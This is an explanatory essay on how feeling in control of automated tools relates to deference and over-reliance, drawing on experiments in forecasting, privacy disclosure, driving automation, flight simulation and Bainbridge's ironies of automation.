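# Illusions of control from technology and deference to machines

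## What it means to feel in control of a tool and to defer to it

An illusion of control is a person's feeling that they are deciding an outcome that depends mostly on chance or on a machine. Psychologists first described it in people playing games of chance. Researchers who study automation are now concerned about it too, because drivers, doctors and pilots spend much of their time supervising machines, and may stop looking for the machine's mistakes if they overestimate their own influence on the result. Researchers disagree about whether this overestimation is why people accept a machine's decisions.

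Consider a driver on a motorway whose car keeps its own lane and its own distance from the car in front. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on the six-step scale of SAE International, a standards body. As Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) explain in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a Level 2 system handles both steering and speed, and the driver must do everything else, which includes watching the road and stepping in. (At Level 3 the system does all the driving and may ask the driver to take over. A Level 2 driver cannot count on being asked.)

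Having control of a tool, feeling in control of it, and deferring to it are three separate things. In a car that steers itself, the driver can turn the wheel or brake at any moment, and the car will respond. Yet the driver leaves nearly all of the steering to the car. With both hands on the wheel as it moves through a bend, the driver may feel that they are steering even though the software makes every correction, or may feel like a passenger even though they have full power to stop the car.

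### Actual control

Actual control is how far a person's action changes the chance of an outcome. Psychologists measure it with a quantity called ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

The value ranges from −1 to +1. It is +1 if the outcome happens every time the person acts and never otherwise, 0 if acting makes no difference, and −1 if acting always prevents an outcome that would otherwise have happened. Suppose someone trying to make a light come on presses a button on 100 occasions and doesn't press it on another 100.

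| | Light comes on | Light stays off | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed | 75 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Button left alone | 75 | 25 | 0.75 |

ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, because the light comes on three times out of four whether or not the person presses. If it had come on after only 25 of the 100 non-presses, ΔP would have been 0.50, a good deal of control, but the experience of pressing would have been the same. Only the second row, which records the non-presses, would differ, and a person who always presses never sees those results. Similarly, the lift passenger in *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* pushes the call button several times and feels that this made the lift come sooner, without having watched what happens after a single push.

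Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015) ran this set-up as an online experiment in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*. Participants tried to make a computer ping by pressing the space bar when a blue triangle appeared. After 40 trials, they rated their control on a slider from −100 (total prevention) to 100 (total control). The probability of a ping was 0.75 in one condition and 0.25 in the other, whether or not they pressed, so ΔP was zero in both. Participants still gave higher ratings on average when the ping came often, but the effect was uneven. Among the 127 people in the first experiment, the median rating in the frequent-ping condition was 3, close to the true value of zero, while the higher-rating half averaged 43. The illusion is a group tendency that many individuals do not show.

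An illusion of control does not have to come from vanity. With a few dozen trials, chance alone will often make pressing look useful. For example, 16 successes in 20 presses and 14 in 20 non-presses give an observed ΔP of 0.10, even if the true value is zero. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports that people's claims of control followed such accidental correlations, and that simulated observers who were sensitive to these correlations but otherwise unbiased produced the same illusions.

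An experimenter can fix ΔP in advance, but *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that almost nobody knows its value outside the laboratory. It can also vary a great deal within one activity. Suppose that on a motorway the software alone holds the lane through 999 bends in 1,000, and an attentive driver rescues the remaining one. ΔP for paying attention is then 0.001 over the whole journey, but 1 on the bend where the software fails. A driver who learns from ordinary bends will conclude that attention makes no difference, and will be nearly right until the bend where it is needed.

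### Felt control and the sense of agency

Felt control is the extent to which a person believes or feels that their action decides the outcome. When it exceeds actual control, the person has an illusion of control. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975), which named the effect from studies of lotteries and card-cutting, defined it slightly differently, as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. These two errors usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. A driver can correctly expect to arrive safely and still be wrong about whose steering is keeping the car in its lane. For questions about machines, the belief about control is the one to measure, as the ping experiment did by asking participants about it directly.

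Psychologists also study something narrower, the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an event through one's own action. A driver may know that software is turning the wheel and still experience the turn as their own. The simplest measure is a rating, such as how much control a person felt over a moving dot, from 1 to 7. Ratings are easily biased, so researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. The participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and presses a key when they choose. A tone follows a quarter of a second later. The participant then reports where the hand was at the press or at the tone. People who cause the tone tend to place the press later, and the tone earlier, than they do when either event happens alone. This shift disappears when the movement is involuntary.

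Wen and colleagues note that binding is noisy and needs many trials. A more serious problem is that it agrees with people's own ratings in some studies but not in others. Ratings probably depend more on inference and expectation, while binding depends more on how a causal link alters the perception of time. So a finding that some machine "reduces the sense of agency" strictly applies only to the measure that produced it, and a change of a few hundredths of a second in perceived timing is quite different from a driver's belief about who is driving.

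### Deference and over-reliance

Deference means letting a machine's output or action replace one's own judgement. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, insist on this distinction because the two do not always match in practice. A person may, for example, distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

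A person can agree with a machine without deferring to it. If a doctor has already settled on a diagnosis and the computer then offers the same one, an observer cannot tell from the doctor's final answer whether the doctor relies on the computer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point about experiments in general. For this reason, most researchers ask for a first answer, show the advice and then ask for a final answer, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did.

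Over-reliance is deferring to a machine when it is wrong and the person could have found out. Under-reliance, its opposite, is rejecting advice that was right. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often either happens. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice on questions with two possible answers, and 90 are right. One user follows all of them and answers 90 questions correctly. Another rejects 5 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, and answers 91 correctly. Their scores are almost the same, but the first user followed wrong advice 10 times and never rejected right advice, while the second did the former 4 times and the latter 5 times.

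| | User who follows everything | User who rejects 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, of 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct final answers, of 100 | 90 | 91 |

The two users' scores differ by one point, although the first user caught none of the machine's errors and the second caught most of them. If each error were a missed cancer and each needless rejection an extra scan, that difference would matter a great deal to a hospital. The table also shows why the definition needs the words "could have found out". If both users have the same skill and information, the first could have caught at least the 6 errors that the second caught. Perhaps neither could have caught the other 4, in which case following the machine's advice on those was bad luck.

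Counting how often people follow advice does not show whether they follow the right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. The pair scores 100% if the user overrides only the wrong advice, and 33.3% if the user overrides only right advice. Final accuracy was the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so their results may not carry over to clinicians and pilots.

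Researchers who count over-reliance as a separate category disagree about what belongs in it. The older definition includes any acceptance of wrong advice. A stricter one includes only cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the wrong answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the advice with what the person would have achieved alone. By this measure, following poor advice does no harm if the person would have done equally badly without it. The stricter definition is cleaner, but it misses a kind of case that matters for safety, such as a doctor whose first guess was also wrong and who had the decisive test result to hand but did not open it because the computer agreed.

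Measured rates of over-reliance also depend on which cases are counted, and an average over easy and hard cases can hide over-reliance in the hard ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI's help. Those figures suggest that over-reliance is rare and that under-reliance is the larger problem. But when the AI systems agreed with one another on a wrong answer, teams that had been right at first gave up their answer more than 10% of the time.

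### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, an older term from research on cockpits and control rooms, describes one way people come to over-rely on machines. It is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. In an error of commission, a person does what the machine wrongly recommends, as when a driver follows the navigation system into a street that a sign marks as closed. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver sees brake lights ahead but waits for a collision warning that never comes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this tendency erodes a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully, even when the user keeps full formal power to overrule it.

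Complacency is too little monitoring of a machine that usually works. A complacent driver is looking at a phone, and so does not compare the brake lights ahead with the silence of the warning system. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This suggests that complacency is more than inexperience, but it does not show whether these people felt in control, felt superfluous or were merely busy.

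### Why deferring can be reasonable

Deference is not in itself a mistake. Suppose an adviser answers 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly, the user alone answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions. The adviser will be right on about 27 of these (100 × 0.9 × 0.3) and the user on about 7 (100 × 0.1 × 0.7). A user who cannot tell in which disagreements the adviser is wrong will get the most answers right by always deferring.

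According to what philosophers call the track-record argument, users should defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the argument's strongest conclusion, that the system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons altogether because mixing in a weaker judgement only lowers accuracy. He rejects this conclusion because AI systems are opaque and give no sign of uncertainty when they are wrong, and because a good record can persuade users that the system has already taken into account whatever they know. He prefers to treat the output as one weighty reason among others. Users should still defer by default, but not if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, if signs of bias or recurring error appear, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if they know something that the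 system plausibly did not take into account. The last exception applies, for example, to a driver who sees a police officer waving traffic into the opposite lane.

Under both positions, the user should follow the machine in ordinary cases, but they differ on whether the user keeps thinking. Only a user who keeps thinking can notice the police officer or identify some of the 7 questions on which they know better than the machine. Lange concedes that his account is demanding in practice. The user has to keep spending time and effort checking a system that is nearly always right.

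### The claim and its two links

The claim that technology makes people defer to it by giving them an illusion of control has two parts. The first is that buttons, wheels and settings make people feel more control than they have. The second is that people who feel in control accept the machine's decisions without checking them.

Two claims need separate evidence: that technology can give people an illusion of control, and that feeling in control makes them more likely to defer to a machine. A lottery player can have a strong illusion of control with no adviser to defer to, and a radiologist can follow a wrong computer marking without feeling in control of anything. Testing the first claim requires a measure of felt control and a known ΔP, the difference a person's action makes to the probability of the outcome. Testing the second requires changing how much control people feel while keeping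 the machine's accuracy the same, then counting how much wrong advice they accept. Feeling in control might instead make people defer less, since someone who feels that the outcome is theirs to decide might check the advice more.

Four accounts of deference compete here:

- People who feel in control defer because they believe that they could step in whenever it mattered, so letting the machine carry on seems safe.
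- People defer because they have lost the feeling of control; Wen and colleagues suggest that a driver without a sense of agency over the car may disengage and rely on the system too much.
- People defer because checking takes effort and seems not to pay, whatever they feel about control.
- Institutions produce deference by giving people nominal control, a formal power to approve, override or stop a machine that they have no effective means of using.

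## The view that feeling in control leads people to defer

On this view, people defer to a machine because they think they are still in control. Doctors who can reject any suggestion, or drivers whose hands are on the wheel, believe they are making the decisions while the machine does the work. The same doctors might refuse a system whose diagnoses they could not change, but an approval button removes that objection. The button may also make checking feel less urgent, since nothing seems final until the doctor agrees. If the view is right, a safeguard that keeps a person in charge can increase the deference it was designed to prevent.

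### A veto makes handing over seem reversible

People often want to keep control over work they give to an AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, found that many would let an AI system do a large part of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 230 of 392 trials, rejected its help in 114 and delegated fully in 48. Even when they trusted the AI highly, they kept control in 79.3% of trials. These results show that people want a veto, but not how having one affects them, and someone who chooses to verify may still verify badly.

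Some arithmetic shows how a veto could mislead. Suppose a machine gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and a doctor working alone gets 6 wrong. Handing over outright would be a bad bargain. If the doctor keeps a veto and never overrules correct advice, the number of errors that get through is

10 × (1 − q)

where q is the share of the machine's errors that the doctor catches. A doctor who believes that q is 0.9 expects one error and hands over. If q is really 0.2, eight errors get through, two more than if the doctor had worked alone. The doctor's felt control exceeds their actual control, and that mistake alone has turned a sensible refusal into a harmful acceptance.

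Doctors can easily overestimate q, because they know about the errors they caught but may never hear about the ones they missed. Believing that q is high may also lower it, if doctors who expect to notice any serious error read scans less carefully.

### A small adjustment wins acceptance

The best evidence that control makes people accept a machine comes from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, participants chose whether to stake a bonus on the forecasts of a statistical model or on those of a person, usually themselves. The forecasts were of either the success of business students or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state. The model was more accurate in every study, and in the airline task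 people's errors were 90% to 97% larger than the model's. Yet participants who had watched the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. In three of the four studies that compared the two groups, this was true even of participants who had just watched the model beat the human forecaster.

If people reject algorithms because they cannot tolerate errors they are powerless to correct, letting them correct some might help. The same researchers tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In a university laboratory, 288 participants saw nine facts about each of 20 real high school students and predicted how the students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They also learned, truthfully, that analysts had built a model from the same kinds of facts about thousands of students, and that its forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average.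 Participants earned $5 if their official forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error.

Before forecasting, participants in three of the four groups chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count towards the bonus. These groups differed only in what changes they could make to the model's forecasts if they chose them. The researchers repeated the experiment online with 816 people, a maximum bonus of 50 cents and tighter limits on the changes.

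| Study | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | 68% |

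A fourth laboratory group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked, without first choosing whether to use the model. They moved the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 4.7 among people who had chosen the model and could move its forecasts by at most 10.

Among online participants, cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many chose the model. Those with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not more control. They add that they tested only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so a 1-percentile limit might have put people off and a 20-percentile limit might have attracted more of them.

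Under the payment rule, this control was worth little. At the model's usual error of 17.5 percentiles, an online participant earned 20 cents. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would have cut the error to 15.5 at best, and the participant would still have earned 20 cents. With a set of students for whom the model's error was higher or lower than usual, the same perfect adjustments could have gained at most 10 cents. Yet letting participants make such small adjustments raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points.

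The view predicts this result, but the result does not show an illusion of control. Participants had to type out a sentence stating the limit on their changes, so they knew how small it was. They may have overestimated how much a change of 2 percentiles could help them, or they may have disliked having no say. The researchers asked about satisfaction, confidence and expected errors, but had no measure of felt control that could separate these explanations.

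People who adjust a machine's answer may instead come to feel that it is their own, and so later stop wanting to change it. The third study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* comes closest to testing this. It had 818 online participants and two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and a quarter could adjust them freely. Participants then rated their satisfaction, learned how well they had done and picked a method for the second round.

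People who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, and those whose adjustments were limited were as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. They also rated the model's accuracy higher relative to their own. They were more willing to give up control in the second round, when 30% chose to use the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who'd had no control in the first round.

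The researchers point out a flaw in the comparison. Participants who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on their errors. The other participants got that feedback and may have learned from it that they were poor forecasters. That would make them more willing to rely on the model, whether or not its forecasts had come to feel like their own.

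The review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a similar pattern among people who make forecasts with software. Letting them choose the statistical model and its settings can raise their satisfaction and lead them to make fewer changes to its output. They may make fewer changes because they feel the forecast is theirs, or because the forecast is better, since the review notes that people are often good at avoiding the worst models.

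A recent replication also found that people are more likely to use a model when they can adjust its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered study, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Rentals averaged 190 an hour, and the model was off by about 80. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 51.1% chose to use them. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model. Half the participants also saw charts of how the model worked, but this made little difference. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of the rest. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts, but letting people adjust the predictions clearly had a larger effect.

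*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that, across three kinds of task, people who believed more strongly that an AI system would be right were substantially more likely to delegate to it. But such beliefs do not seem to explain why permission to adjust a model led people to choose it more often in Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory study and first online study. The groups in those studies differed greatly in how often they chose the model, but showed no notable differences in confidence or expected error.

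The effect also occurs with human advice. In another experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of a previous participant. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%. People seem more willing to rely on any fallible adviser if they can amend the advice.

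### Control over one part passes for control over the whole

A person can be right about having one kind of control and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a driver decides when to switch on the lane-keeping system, but that doesn't ensure that the software will handle the next bend. Most of the evidence for this kind of mistake comes from research on privacy.

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, distinguish control over releasing personal information from control over who sees it and what they do with it. Once someone has posted a photograph, the harm depends mostly on what other people do with it. The researchers suggest that people focus on the release because it is the step in front of them, their attention is limited, and they tend to overrate the importance of their own actions. The researchers call the result a control paradox,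 in which more control over release leads people to disclose so much that they end up more exposed. Brandimarte, Acquisti and colleagues (2009), in *Privacy Concerns and Information Disclosure*, had earlier called this an "illusion of control hypothesis".

In their first experiment, they invited 132 students to join a new campus networking site and answer 40 questions, some of them intrusive, any of which the students could skip. They told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The first group answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions on average, and the second 61.5%. The reported test statistic implies a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

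By ΔP, the first group had more control over publication, because answering a question raised the chance of publication from 0 to 1 for them and from 0 to 0.5 for the second group. Oddly, the second group disclosed less even though disclosure was safer for them. The lottery halved both the risk and the benefit of each answer, so an answer worth giving if publication was certain should still have been worth giving, unless writing it took too much effort. To check for a difference in effort, Brandimarte and colleagues counted the words in answers to open-ended questions, and found no significant difference between the groups.

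The second experiment, with 200 students, kept the lottery and also varied whether the audience was students only or students and faculty. Students facing the lottery said they felt less control, as intended. They also answered fewer intrusive questions when faculty could read the answers. The audience mattered less among students who were certain of publication. Students whose profiles had a 50% chance of reaching only other students reported more worry about privacy than those whose profiles would certainly reach both students and faculty.

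The claim that control distracts people from the audience calls for some caution because it rests on an interaction that was barely significant (F = 4.12, p ≈ 0.04). The paper also reports t = 0.864 and p = 0.052 for the effect of the faculty audience when publication was certain. A t of that size implies a p-value of about 0.39, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong.

A lottery also adds uncertainty, which people may dislike for its own sake. The third experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked 134 students 10 yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and said they planned to publish the anonymous answers. For one group, answering a question counted as permission to publish the answer. Two other groups gave permission by ticking boxes, with one group ticking a single box for all the answers and the other a separate box for each.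 A fourth group ticked one box for the answers and separate boxes to allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, details that would make them much easier to identify.

Everyone who had the single box for all the answers ticked it, and everyone in the fourth group also agreed to publish all three personal details. The researchers' measure of willingness to disclose was based on the share of answers that students both gave and agreed to publish. Compared with the group that had no box, it was 0.25 higher with a single box, 0.36 higher with a box for each question and 0.24 higher when the personal details were included. The fourth group faced a clearly higher risk of identification, but answered the sensitive questions about as freely as the group with a single box and no personal details to release.

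Brandimarte and colleagues think that the boxes worked partly by easing people's worries about privacy. When they took reported privacy concern into account, the three effects fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.18, so concern accounts for only about an eighth to a quarter of the effect. Even this part is open to doubt, because Masur and Ranzini closely replicated three other well-known privacy studies and found that people who worried more about privacy disclosed more. They did not repeat the control paradox experiments, so their result counts against the proposed explanation but does not test the original effect.

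It is also hard to call the students' choices mistakes because, as Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge, there is no objective standard for how much a person should reveal. They argue that people responded to things that should not matter much, such as an explicit tick-box, and ignored things that should, such as becoming identifiable. That is good evidence that control over one step can reassure people about later steps they do not control. But nobody in these experiments was taking advice from a machine, so extending the result to a doctor or driver who does relies on analogy.

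### From accepting a machine to missing its errors

The forecasting experiments do involve a machine's advice, but people did better when they relied on it. In the laboratory and the first online study, groups that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not, because more of them chose to use the model. In the second round of the two-round study, people who used the model and could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. On this evidence, giving people a little control is a good way to get them to accept useful advice.

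These experiments could hardly have shown over-reliance, because participants had the same facts about each student as the model did and could not get more. By contrast, a doctor can examine the patient again, and a driver can look at the road. Dietvorst and colleagues say that larger adjustments might improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

People can also choose a model without following it closely. In the first online study, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles chose it far more often than people who could not adjust them at all. But the forecasts they submitted were not detectably closer to the model's, because their adjustments largely offset their greater willingness to use it. The tighter limits did bring forecasts closer to the model's, since they left less room for adjustment.

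*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tests for harm more directly. In this online experiment, 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Some participants delegated the prediction completely, while others could monitor and adjust the recommendation. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the recommendation raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendations were least accurate, and overall accuracy fell.

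This looks like the false veto in the doctor example, since people accepted the algorithm on the understanding that they could correct it, then did not correct it where it mattered most. But failing to correct bad recommendations cannot alone explain the fall in accuracy, because those recommendations also stand under complete delegation. Participants must also have made some of the algorithm's better recommendations worse.

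Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is, and whether they can examine the information behind the recommendation. In the bicycle experiment, control sometimes helped. Of the 280 participants, 68 outperformed the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this to mean that some people could spot the model's weaknesses and correct them.

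Whether feeling in control makes people miss errors is a further question. Sele and Chugunova varied what participants could do, and people may have left the worst recommendations alone because they couldn't recognise them, however much in control they felt. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements, although the decision was always theirs. The researchers varied when the support arrived, not how much control people felt, so being in charge may have made participants less wary or may only have failed to protect them.

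## The view that losing the feeling of control leads people to defer

The opposite view is that people defer to machines because they have stopped feeling in control. A driver steering through a bend predicts where the car will go and notices if it goes somewhere else, but doesn't need to predict this when the car steers itself. Over time, drivers may come to feel that they have nothing to do with the car's movements, and stop looking for its mistakes or feeling responsible for them. If the software then steers wrongly in a bend, the car follows it because the driver isn't ready to correct the steering.

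In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) review research relevant to these steps. People monitor events they control more closely than events they don't. Brain activity linked to monitoring the results of an action is weaker when the sense of agency is weak. People who act under orders also feel less agency than people who choose freely, and Pagliari and colleagues suggest that losing agency to a machine could similarly weaken the sense of responsibility that normally regulates behaviour. Wen and colleagues think that a driver who feels no agency over a Level 2 car may treat it as a Level 3 car, which would ask for help when it needed it.

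But Pagliari and colleagues also argue that people are less willing to accept a system that takes away their sense of agency, and may switch it off or refuse to delegate to it. They would then defer less. The two effects could occur in different people. A driver who dislikes feeling like a passenger may never turn the system on, while one who uses it every day, or whose employer requires it, may gradually disengage.

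### How researchers measure the feeling

Tests of this view need a measure of the sense of agency. The two most common are people's ratings of how much control they feel and intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect. Suppose someone watching a clock hand correctly reports when they pressed a key if the press has no effect, and when a tone sounded if they did not cause it. When their key press causes a tone 250 milliseconds later, they report the press 15 milliseconds late and the tone 45 milliseconds early, so the interval they report is 190 milliseconds, 60 shorter than the actual one.

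A quicker method is to ask people how long the interval lasted. This suits tasks where people can't watch a clock hand, but it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has moved.

A rating can rise without any change in binding, for example if someone concludes from a good result that they were in control. Wen and colleagues also point out that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if their sense of agency is the same in all. For example, ratings often fall as the delay between action and effect grows, although people still perceive that the action caused the effect.

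### The flight-simulator experiment

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to test whether automation weakens the sense of agency. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in flying. Each supervised a simulated aircraft on a fixed flight path. When another aircraft appeared on the path, the software always detected the conflict, and the display circled the other aircraft in red. The participant or the software then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. How these steps were divided between them varied.

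| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Software | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Software | Software | Person |
| Full automation | Software | Software | Software |

A green light and a sound marked when the command took effect. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine trials at one level of automation, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

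With each step up in automation, participants estimated a longer delay and rated their own part in the manoeuvre lower. At the first three levels, they were timing the same gap between their button press and the message, so having chosen and set the heading affected how long that gap seemed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action, as well as seeing its result, contribute to the sense of agency.

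However, automation did not significantly change estimates of the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, although earlier studies had usually found binding at even shorter delays. Berberian and colleagues propose that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task, but they did not test this explanation. Under full automation, participants pressed no button, so they timed the delay from the light and sound instead. Any difference between full automation and the other levels could come from the missing press.

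Within each participant, longer estimates went with lower ratings, and the average correlation was −0.84. Berberian and colleagues take this as evidence that binding tracks the feeling of agency. But each correlation used only four pairs of values, one for each level of automation. Anything else that changed steadily with automation, such as the number of steps participants carried out themselves, would also have correlated with both measures.

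Berberian's experiment is good evidence that taking work away from people can weaken their sense of agency. In other joystick experiments, such as those in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), assistance raised felt control until the machine did nearly everything. Berberian's participants were not under an illusion, since they did less of the work and correctly reported causing less of the result. The researchers also did not test whether participants who felt less agency were more likely to accept a bad heading, so the experiment does not show that a weaker sense of agency leads to deference.

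### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An older argument, which does not depend on measuring anyone's feelings, explains how machines could come to decide by default. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls keep a process steady and an operator takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate such plants because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator has to watch for faults and, on rare occasions, deal with the most difficult ones.

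Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner tends to overshoot and make it swing around the target. After monitoring for long enough, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may then be unable to tell whether the process is swinging because of a fault or because of their own corrections. Operators also usually take over only when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

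The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on much less information. She also worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned in years of manual control, and that their successors would never have a chance to learn them. The same concern applies to doctors who learn to read scans with a computer's help.

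Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

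Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the machine's decisions. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person and do so faster, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. It is unclear how human judgement can be good enough for this if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

Researchers call the resulting difficulties the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An operator who is out of the loop is slow to detect failures, does not understand what the system is doing and struggles to choose what to do next. Ueda and colleagues mention the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as a possible example. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) still uses Bainbridge's argument to examine three fields that depend heavily on technology.

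Pagliari and colleagues suggest that losing the sense of agency may contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem. They also list reduced vigilance, overconfidence in the system and poor awareness of the situation as possible causes, and say the mechanisms are still poorly understood. Bainbridge's operators would struggle even if their sense of agency were intact, because they would still lack practice and up-to-date information. Wen and colleagues describe a study in which drivers using cruise control were slower to brake in an emergency. They think this was probably because the drivers were not physically ready to brake and needed time to switch tasks, neither of which requires a change in felt control.

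Losing control does not always make people passive, either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators, who had presumably lost some control to the machine, switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

### Keeping people involved

The remedy is to keep people acting, so that they can still intervene and still feel responsible for the outcome. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, she says training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. Training could be expensive, because the most reliable systems give operators the least practice and so may require the most training.

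She also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. If operators are supposed to check a computer's decisions, she says, it should make them at a pace and by methods the operators can follow. But keeping operators involved can also make performance worse. In a study Bainbridge cites, computer assistance had this effect because the operator went on making the decisions and had to check the computer as well. She also rejects the idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, since they would stop trusting it.

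Researchers who emphasise the sense of agency propose changing how machines behave. Wen and colleagues want cars to detect what drivers intend and help them do it, without taking over completely. Pagliari and colleagues recommend showing people what a system is about to do. In one experiment they describe, a display showed the word "AVOID" and an arrow before an automated manoeuvre, and people felt more in control and found the system more acceptable. In another, a piloting aid that displayed its confidence in each option increased people's feeling of control, their trust in the decision and their performance.

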